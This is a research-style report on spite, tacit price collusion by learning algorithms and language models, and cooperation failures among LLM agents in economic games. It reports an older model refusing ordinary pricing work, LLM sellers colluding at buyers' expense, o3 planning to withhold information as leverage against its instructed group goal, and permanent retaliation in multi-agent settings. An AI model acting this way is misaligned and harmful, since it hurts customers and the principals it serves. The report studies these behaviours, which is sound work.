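Hamilton stated the condition in terms of relatedness, measured against the average in the competing population. A victim less closely related than average has a negative relatedness, and selection favours harming it if the size of that negative number is greater than the attacker's loss divided by the victim's loss. This is the rule for Ann, with negative relatedness in place of α. In a group of five unrelated competitors, each has a relatedness of −0.25 to the others, so the animal in the example exactly breaks even. Gardner and West (2004) argued that competition among neighbours lets spite evolve more easily than biologists had assumed,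 because a small local group works like the group of four even when the whole population is large.

Spite can also support fairness. In an ultimatum game over 10 pounds, turning down an offer of 2 pounds costs the responder 2 pounds and the proposer 8, so the responder again pays 0.25 pounds for each pound the proposer loses. In Forber and Smead's (2014) model of how such behaviour might evolve, fair play was more likely to evolve when players tended to meet others who behaved differently from themselves, but spite evolved too.

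A spiteful responder can profit because proposers offer more to avoid being rejected. A responder with an α of 0.5 would reject any offer below about 3.33 pounds. A proposer who knows this offers that much, so the responder never has to reject anything, whereas a responder who cared only about money could be offered a few pence. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls this spite as a commitment device. It works like Ann throwing her steering wheel out of the car, except that a spiteful Ann can keep the wheel because she really would rather crash. The other side has to be able to see the spite, and the paper cites models in which selection does not favour spiteful preferences if nobody can observe them.

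### When only rank counts

Some contests reward people only for finishing ahead of others. With two players, this is equivalent to an α of 1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann ties with Bob whether they both cooperate for 3 points a round or both defect for 1. If she defects while he cooperates, she gets 5 points ahead. If Bob then retaliates and they both drop to 1 point a round, her rank doesn't fall, so she has no reason to cooperate, however high the discount factor.

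If Ann harms Bob to win a prize, that is predation, and she has no malice in the strict sense. If she wants to be ahead of him for its own sake, she does want his loss. The two motives may be hard to tell apart in practice. Jeon and Mago cite experiments by Jauernig and colleagues in which people competed and then played a joy-of-destruction game. The competition could make people more destructive even after it was over.

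The number of rivals matters in tournaments, as it does for the nesting animals. With a hundred entrants, a player who gives up points to hurt one opponent falls behind the other 98. But spite can still help a player win, especially near the top of the table, where there may be only one rival left to beat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* addresses this problem for strategy tournaments like the ones in which Robert Axelrod identified tit for tat.

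### Malice in AI systems

Clifton lists *conflict-prone preferences*, along with incompatible commitments, as a possible cause of conflict between AGIs. These preferences shrink the range of settlements an agent likes better than fighting. They include a taste for risk, "unforgivingness" (the agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its favourite settlement), and spite. An agent that wanted only to minimise its opponent's utility would lose nothing it valued by fighting, though Clifton thinks such extreme cases unlikely.

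Milder spite still narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. In the earlier example of war over a prize of 100, that range was any split that gave A between 50 and 70. If each side counts every unit the other loses as half a unit gained, the range shrinks to between about 57 and 63. If each counts it as a full unit gained (α = 1), the range disappears. A narrower range leaves less room for errors about the other side's strength or costs, so the two are more likely to fight even if neither likes fighting for its own sake.

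Macé and colleagues discuss how an AI might come to have such preferences. They use "spite" for what this report calls malice, including vengefulness and hostility to particular groups.

An AI system could become spiteful if developers train systems against each other and keep whichever scores highest. As with the nesting animals, a system can then do better by giving up some of its own score to reduce a rival's. It might come to have the rival's loss as a goal and keep that goal after training. An AI might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good, or because being known as spiteful wins concessions, as in the ultimatum game.

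Macé and colleagues also point out that training may fail to correct excessive revenge. Suppose two systems learn to cooperate because each threatens to retaliate permanently if the other defects. The threat works, so neither carries it out, and training never penalises a system for its readiness to punish far too harshly. Such a system might behave well until an opponent defects by accident, and then retaliate permanently.

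Macé and colleagues base their remedies on these causes. Developers could select systems on their absolute scores, reward them for benefiting others, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filter vindictive behaviour out of the training examples. None of these changes requires making the AI less intelligent, and Macé and colleagues stress that the changes should not make it much less competitive.

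One objection is that others may offer worse deals to an AI they know to be free of spite. Macé and colleagues accept this but expect the effect to be small, partly because opponents may not know enough about the AI's preferences to react to a change in them. If so, the case for spite as a commitment device is also weaker, since it too depends on opponents knowing the AI's preferences. A stronger objection is that developers who have already failed to make an AI share their goals may not be able to shape its goals at all. Macé and colleagues are not confident that they can. Either motives formed early in training would have to persist predictably, or the AI's final goals would have to follow closely from what the training rewards.

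It would also require a way of recognising spite, and in 2023 Macé and colleagues listed tests for it among the work still to be done. Spite is hard to recognise because an AI should sometimes punish others to deter them, and one that punishes for this reason can look just like one that enjoys it. If nobody else is watching, a round that both players know is the last might help to tell them apart, because punishment can no longer deter anyone. In Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, destruction rose sharply in the final round.

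## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high together

In the prisoner's dilemma and in war, the parties waste value because they fail to cooperate. Rival sellers who keep their prices high together do cooperate, but this harms their customers.

If a product costs 20 per unit to make and buyers want 100 − *P* units at price *P*, they buy 80 units at a price of 20. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 100 and the least keen just over 20, so buyers pay on average 40 less per unit than they were willing to, for a total gain of 3,200. At higher prices, some of that gain goes to the sellers and some disappears.

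| Price | Units sold | Sellers earn | Buyers gain | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,800 |

Sellers earn the most at a price of 60. The 800 is lost because they don't make 40 more units, even though buyers would have paid more for them than they cost to make.

Two sellers of the same product who share this market are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a price of 60, each earns 800. If one cuts its price to 59, it takes every customer and earns 1,599. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to about 20 and neither earns anything. The threat of retaliation can prevent undercutting, as it did for Ann and Bob, if δ is at least about 0.5. With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose, so the threshold rises to two-thirds with three sellers and 0.9 with ten.

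Economists call this *collusion*, or *tacit collusion* if the sellers never discuss it. It is predation rather than malice. A price of 60 is efficient for the sellers as a group and inefficient only if we also count the buyers.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Computer programs can learn to collude without being told to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear demonstration, using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that scores every price it could charge after each combination of last period's prices. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates one entry using the profit it just made and its estimate of future profit. It starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts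 to those with the best scores.

The programs were given no information about the market and could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to make, and the products differed a little, so a seller could charge slightly more than its rival without losing every customer. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92.

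Two programs ended up with 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over the competitive level. Three programs got 64 per cent and four got 56 per cent.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its own price, for example from a shared 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the original cut lost money for the program that made it. Collusion also depended on the weight given to future profits (δ), as the theory predicts. When δ was 0.35 instead of 0.95, the programs got only 16 per cent of the extra profit.

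Some economists doubt that all results of this kind involve retaliation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier work in which learning programs with limited exploration reached high prices, even though they had too little memory to threaten retaliation. The cause of the high prices matters for the claim that intelligence prevents harm. If a program charges too much because it hasn't learned that undercutting is profitable, a more skilful program would undercut, and buyers would benefit. But if undercutting would trigger retaliation, as it did among the programs of Calvano and colleagues, a more skilful program would keep its price high.

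### Language models as sellers

Unlike Q-learning programs, which start with no information about markets, language models are trained on a great deal of text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for two firms in the same market for 300 periods. Each copy received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

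The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged about 1.69 with the version about undercutting competitors, and were higher with the version that stressed profit, which also brought profits close to a monopoly's. A shopkeeper could easily choose between these wordings without realising that the choice affects what customers pay.

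The models' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting the competitor, and asked for a new price. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup, but they show that the notes influenced the prices.

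In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and the firms earned about 43 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly. After two years of progress, the models still did not compete, although GPT-5.2 colluded less successfully than GPT-4 had.

### More sellers and different sellers

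Real competitors may use different software, and there are often more than two of them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both differences with a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, running each condition ten times for up to 1,000 periods. Two models told to value the future charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one was told to value only the present, and to 7 per cent when one was not given its rival's past prices. When a model competed against a Q-learning program, the markup was between 2 and 8 per cent. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed.

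Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion fell as the number of sellers rose, to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. However, they measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition should push prices lower when there are more sellers, and we can calculate by how much from their demand formula.

| Sellers | Price charged | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Above that price |
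|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Measured this way, four sellers overcharged as much as two did, and three charged exactly what a monopolist would. The five sellers never settled on a common price, so their figure is the average of the lowest price in the last period. Extra sellers still helped buyers, but by less than the original percentages suggest. An older review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes a similar pattern in a study of deep-learning programs. Their profits fell quickly as sellers joined but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten sellers.

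In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four firms set prices for 200 periods using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with little or no reasoning. Some runs mixed models from different companies. When all four firms used the same model, firms using Claude earned 79 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Firms using GPT earned none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

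Sellers who charge too much even for their own good are like those who charge 80 in the simple market. Those sellers and their buyers would both gain if the price fell to 60, so more intelligent sellers would do less harm. But they would have no reason to lower the price below 60.

Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion, though markets with one firm using each model were less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini pushed prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took some of its customers. Lee's study and the one by Keppo and colleagues varied different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Differences in patience or information weaken the threat of retaliation, but two models from different companies may be equally able to retaliate.

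### What happens outside the laboratory

The programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods to settle down at a typical setting. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares such learning times with German petrol stations, which change their prices about once an hour, so a million periods would take 114 years. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but when Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new opponents, the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, which could still mean years at a petrol station.

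Faster methods weaken this objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* also reports that more advanced programs learned to collude much sooner in some runs. The pairs of patient language models that Keppo and colleagues tested needed an average of 195 periods, or about eight days if prices are set hourly.

Another objection is that researchers may have studied the wrong software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices.

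The best field evidence comes from those German petrol stations. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose when two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites evidence that such software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had just been better at finding profitable prices, stations without rivals should have gained too. This pattern fits collusion, but it doesn't show whether the programs punished price cuts.

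Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and colleagues (2026) in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms, though the adopters may have differed in other ways. Prices can also rise for simpler reasons. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay (2023) showing that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, all sellers' prices go up.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) says the size of the threat from self-learning programs is still disputed. Keppo and colleagues say that firms began using language models too recently to have generated much public data. The experiments show that these systems can collude, but no one knows how often they do so in real markets.

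### Who is included in the cooperation

There is some evidence that more intelligent human sellers cooperate better. According to Fish and colleagues, Han, Huffman and Liu (2024) found that managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated the profit from undercutting, started more price wars and earned less. This resembles the results of Proto and colleagues, except that the extra money in their experiments came from the researchers. In a market it comes from customers, who pay higher prices and would therefore be better off if the managers were less intelligent.

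In principle, a deal could recover the 800 that the sellers waste, so someone who thinks harm is unintelligent could reply that the sellers are not yet intelligent enough. The buyers could pay the sellers 2,000 to charge 20 per unit, which would leave the sellers with 2,000 instead of 1,600 and the buyers with 1,200 instead of 800. But thousands of buyers would have to organise this, and each would prefer to enjoy the low price while others paid for it. The sellers' intelligence does nothing to solve this social dilemma among the buyers.

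Clever sellers also have a better way to recover the lost 800. If they knew the most each buyer would pay, they could charge almost that much. They would sell all 80 units and take nearly all of the 3,200. Almost nothing would be lost, but the buyers would be worse off than at a price of 60. An outcome can therefore be efficient for everyone, including outsiders such as these buyers, and still leave the outsiders with almost nothing.

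Buyers in this market do best when the sellers remain in their prisoner's dilemma, and competition law tries to prevent sellers from escaping it. But *Learning to Charge More* notes that coordination without communication is generally lawful in the United States. The algorithmic pricing cases that have reached American courts involved agreements between people. In one, sellers of posters on Amazon wrote software to carry out a price-fixing deal.

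It is unclear whether telling a model not to collude is enough. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affected GPT-5-mini's behaviour. But Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it between language models, while outside enforcement did.

A seller could also give some weight to buyers' interests for their own sake. When Fish and colleagues were choosing a model, they asked several to set prices for a firm with no competitors. Two of the three runs with Claude 2.1, an older model, ended early because it refused. One refusal included a concern about taking advantage of consumers. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs, so Fish and colleagues chose it for their experiment.

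## Language models in games of cooperation

The price-setting models cooperated with each other at their customers' expense. Most experiments on cooperation have no third party like those customers, so whatever the players fail to produce together is lost. If such losses come from a lack of intelligence, more capable models should lose less. Experiments since early 2025 give little support to that prediction, and not much more to the prediction that more capable models lose more.

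### Paying into a common pot

In a *public goods game*, players put money into a common pot, which grows before they share it equally, whatever each put in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play this game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and the researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6. With all seven in one group, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it earns about 15 tokens more by contributing nothing than by contributing everything, whatever the others do. But each player ends the round with 12 tokens more if they all contribute everything than if nobody contributes.

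Both totals include a second allowance of 20 tokens. At the start of each round, players could join a group with sanctions, whose members could use this allowance to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent either gave another player one token or took three away.

The researchers compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

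| Model | Reasoning model | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or fewer | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
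| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models all contributed less than the ordinary ones, and cooperation among the copies of o1-mini collapsed. One copy explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". On average, the copies earned slightly less than the 40 tokens each would have had if all seven had kept everything and left each other alone.

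The results for o3-mini fit the paper's title less well. As its reasoning effort rose, it contributed more and earned less. At high effort, its contributions should have brought it about 47.5 tokens a round, but it earned 37. Punishment is the only part of the game that destroys tokens, so it presumably accounts for the difference. The evidence is weak because the researchers could afford only one run each of o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview, compared with five for the others.

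People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and used more punishments than rewards. The language models, including those that contributed about as much as people did, used more rewards than punishments.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the models no goal. A model that keeps its tokens may be aiming for a higher payoff for itself, and one that contributes may be aiming for a higher payoff for the group, so the results can't show which was better at achieving its aim.

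### Helping that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested language models in a game that gave them no reason to free-ride. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other copies. Asking for or sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept what it sent. A public directory listed which copy held each piece. The instructions told every copy to maximise the revenue of the whole group. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything others asked for completed about 204 tasks.

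To find out why the models fell short of this, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When requests were automatic, any shortfall should come from copies failing to send information. When replies were automatic, it should come from copies failing to ask for information or to submit finished tasks. The table gives each result as a percentage of the 204 tasks.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
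|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The weakest model, GPT-4.1-mini, mostly failed because it could not do the work. But o3 did almost perfectly when replies were automatic and very badly when it had to send information itself. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output.

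The researchers also examined 8,807 private notes that the models wrote while playing. Of o3's notes, 39 per cent contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. o3 wrote that one piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such plans in the notes of Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

Judged by the goal in its instructions, o3 played badly. It bargained when bargaining was useless, and a better understanding of the game would have led it to share. Withholding was not spiteful by the definition used here, because o3 lost nothing by it, and it was not successful predation, because o3 gained nothing. o3's mistake fits the claim that harm is unintelligent, but o3-mini, a less capable model, completed three times as many tasks.

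The results for o3-mini show a weakness in the method. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests. Its output fell by two-thirds when the requests became automatic, although this change should have helped. Something about the automatic requests, perhaps their number, must have changed its behaviour, so its 17 per cent result can't measure only unwillingness to help.

Across the eight models, the number of completed tasks correlated only weakly (0.16) with general capability, which the researchers measured by how people rated each model's answers on the website Chatbot Arena. With only eight models, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative.

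### Twenty-five models in the same games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In auctions and other competitive games, the models behaved much alike, with competitiveness scores between 0.28 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

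One of Affonso's charts presents these as rates for the prisoner's dilemma, but according to the methods they combine ten games, including public goods games. The models with the highest and lowest rates also faced different opponents. Nine of the larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, once in each pairing. The other sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more if it meets more cooperators, so the difference in opponents may explain part of the gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because after an opponent had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 per cent.

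Affonso's suggestion that cooperation grows with a model's capacity has the same problem. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small Haiku models about 40 per cent. But only the Haiku models played against other language models.

Trends over time are more reliable, because the small models of each generation faced the same kinds of opponent. OpenAI's "Mini" models cooperated 50 per cent of the time in the GPT-4o generation, 39 per cent in GPT-4.1 and 6 per cent in GPT-5. The rate for Google's "Flash" models rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 29 per cent in 2.5 and 57 per cent in 3. Both companies' models became more capable over these generations, so greater capability cannot by itself explain both trends.

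The models also differed in the tenth round, which the instructions had said would be the last. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. The main prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's, so we can calculate what simplified versions of these three patterns earn over ten rounds.

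| Pattern | Points against tit for tat | Points against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as long as the other player does | 30 | 30 |
| The same, but always defect in the last round | 32 | 28 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

To score the most points against tit for tat, a player should cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. A player that defects throughout gets less than half of the points it could have had. On this evidence, a more skilful selfish player would cooperate until the last round, and only that round would distinguish it from a player that cooperates for its own sake. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not be inclined to apply backward induction.

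### Longer memories and better information

A player needs some memory to cooperate in a long game, because it cannot respond to a defection it has forgotten. Too much memory can also hinder cooperation, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse*. They had each of seven open models play with copies of itself in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. After each round there was a 99 per cent chance of another, up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the models to aim for long-term rewards and varied how many past rounds the models could see.

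In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the players cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time, however many past rounds they could see. In the other 18, cooperation declined as they could see more rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the last two rounds, and in 21 per cent when it could see the last 80.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that one stray defection provokes retaliation, and a model that can see 80 rounds back keeps reading about both long afterwards and goes on defecting. The result resembles grim trigger after an accidental defection. When the researchers replaced the history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone cooperated, most of the cooperation came back, so the cause was the content of the history and not its length alone.

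Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of conflict that left the players worse off by the standard they had been given. In the trust game, in which one player hands over money and relies on the other to return some, Gemma-3-12B's reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19 as its visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80. There was a 99 per cent chance of another round, so future rounds mattered a great deal, and a better player would have forgiven the accident.

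Liu and colleagues gave the small model Mistral-7B extra training on reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds, to test whether thinking about the future would help. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, although the training examples came from only one of them. But 98 per cent of those examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

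Newer models may be better at judging which information about a partner matters. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners that used an extortionate or a generous strategy. They gave each model information about its partner's reputation before the game and a picture of the partner's face after each round.

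The older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) responded to their partner's strategy, reputation and facial expressions. In an analysis that also included human players, average cooperation was 59 per cent with partners of good reputation and 33 per cent with those of bad reputation. It was 55 per cent when the partner's expressions suggested cooperation and 44 per cent when they suggested competition. The partner's strategy had the largest effect. The newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied more on strategy and reputation, and facial expressions influenced them only in some conditions. Some of them kept cooperating in the last round and others consistently defected.

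It makes sense for a player who wants points to base its choices on what its partner does. But its cooperation then depends on the partner, so a model that is better at responding to its partner will cooperate less with an extortioner. De Melo and colleagues warn that the two generations of models differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning.

### Why cleverer agents can crowd each other out

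When agents compete for a limited resource, they may do best by acting differently from one another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents decide each round whether to request a place on a shared resource, such as a charging station. The resource had between one and six places, and the system overloaded if requests exceeded places.

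The simplest agents decided at random whether to request a place. With two places for seven agents, for example, each made a request with probability 2/7. The more sophisticated agents used small, old language models to forecast demand from recent totals. Each had a setting for how far it followed the forecast or did the opposite. Some changed this setting in response to their results, and the most sophisticated could also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes, with similar agents. "Sophistication" here means variety, learning and awareness of others, not intelligence as this report defines it.

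With few places, the sophisticated agents overloaded the system more often than the coin-flippers. With four or more places they overloaded it less often, and their overload rate fell almost to zero when places were plentiful. Johnson's explanation has four steps:

1. Every agent sees the same past totals, so agents that follow their forecasts tend to act together, and so do agents that do the opposite.
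2. As the agents adapt, they typically split into two opposing blocks of three, with one agent left over.
3. When one block makes requests, the other holds back, so there are usually three or four requests.
4. Three requests are too many for one or two places, but four requests fit easily into five.

The result can reverse with almost no change in the agents' behaviour, because a block of three is too large for two places but not for five. Coin-flippers don't form blocks, so the number of places affects them much less. Their calculated overload rate is 32 per cent with two places and 36 per cent with five.

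Forming tribes reduced overload when places were scarce, because it prevented even larger blocks from forming. With two places, the reduction was 12 percentage points. When places were plentiful, forming tribes slightly increased overload, and the agents also wasted capacity, since only three or four of them used the five or six available places.

Johnson's scoring rule may also help explain the reversal. If the requests fit within the system's capacity, each agent that made a request gains a point and each agent that held back loses a point. If the system overloads, the opposite happens. The table shows the seven agents' combined scores.

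| Places | Total score if requests exactly fill the places | Total score with one request too many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | +3 |
| 2 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | −3 |
| 5 | +3 | −5 |
| 6 | +5 | −7 |

With one or two places, the agents score more as a group if they slightly overload the system, so agents that learn from their scores have no reason to treat overload as a failure. With one place, the most sophisticated agents overloaded the system in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of the time. Most of those wins must have come from holding back while others caused an overload. The people who depend on the resource would lose, as buyers do when sellers collude.

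The comparison also favours the coin-flippers, because Johnson set their probability to match the number of places, which the other agents did not know. A separate piece of code, rather than the language models, produced the tribes.

Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) found that language models sharing a limited resource often did worse than coin flips, and that more capable agents caused more failures. According to Johnson, the models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

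*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found a similar problem in newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent had to run its jobs on one of two servers, A or B, before a deadline. In one test, nine agents still had a job to run, and A could take six jobs and B two. A record showed that A, which had been down, was working again. All nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 then chose A, so six jobs succeeded, three failed and B went unused.

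With the other eight agents at A, each agent had a two-in-three chance of success there, but would have been certain to succeed at B. The agents were copies of one model and had received the same prompt, so they were likely to reason alike and choose the same server. This similarity wasted a quarter of the servers' capacity, although some people hope it will make identical reasoners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

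The researchers remedied this without making the agents more intelligent. They put a number in each agent's prompt and didn't say what it was for. When the numbers in a group differed, copies of GPT-6.1 Sol and of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out across the servers and completed more jobs than when the numbers were the same. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue more generally that agents that are each well aligned can still produce unsafe results together when they share finite resources.

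### Intelligence, training or textbook answers

The view that intelligence itself lowers cooperation relies mainly on the public goods game and on o3's refusal to share. But every reasoning model in that game came from OpenAI, as did the three models that Yadav and colleagues found to be mainly unwilling to share. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a reasoning model from Google, shared more than any other model they tested.

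Affonso's data include a better test, because two models played both with and without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within half a percentage point of each other. If reasoning by itself destroyed cooperation, these gaps should have been much larger. Reasoning may still reduce cooperation in some circumstances, since Liu and colleagues found that as histories grew longer, cooperation often declined less when models answered without reasoning first.

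Differences in how developers train their models are a more convincing explanation. In Affonso's analysis, a model's developer accounted for more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Differences in training would also explain why cooperation rose among Google's models but fell among OpenAI's. However, "developer" covers everything a company does differently, so Affonso's data can't show which part of training matters. Models from the same developer can also differ widely, as GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6 per cent. Anthropic's four larger models had very similar rates, but they belonged to two neighbouring generations.

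Models may also recognise a famous game and repeat the textbook answer. When GPT-5 Nano defected, for example, it explained that defection was the dominant strategy, which is the textbook answer for a single round. Researchers often replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but this leaves the familiar payoffs unchanged.

De Melo and colleagues used a *harmony game* to check whether the models were just reciting an answer. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that cooperating always gives a higher payoff, so a player who understands the payoffs should cooperate every time. The older models often didn't, while the reasoning models almost always did. This makes blind recitation less likely in the reasoning models, although they may have learned the textbook answer to both games.

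Recitation also can't easily explain o3's behaviour, because the information-sharing task is not a textbook game. But o3 may have applied a familiar negotiation script where it didn't fit. Training could produce such habits too, so the second and third explanations may partly overlap. Neither explanation implies that a more capable model will cooperate more unless its developer trains it to.

### Prompts, stakes and stated reasons

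Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In one version of Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Luna missed 61 per cent of its deadlines, but 7 per cent after the researchers added 69 words explaining that a failed server might recover. The layout of the status report also mattered. With the same explanation and capacity figures, 1 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried the recovered server when the report was compact, and 99 per cent did when it was more detailed.

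Some models behave more consistently. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules of their public goods game and presented it as a story. Affonso planned to test other cover stories and goals but did not do so on a large scale, so the cooperation rates of those 25 models may not apply to a real negotiation.

The stakes are also very small. Students in the experiments on intelligence and cooperation took real money home, but for a language model the reward is only a number in its prompt. The model may treat the game as a puzzle, a story or a test of whether it behaves well. Affonso cites *More at Stake* (2026), which found that models' cooperation changes with the size of the stakes. Those stakes were imaginary too, and raising them may mostly change what kind of scenario the model treats the game as.

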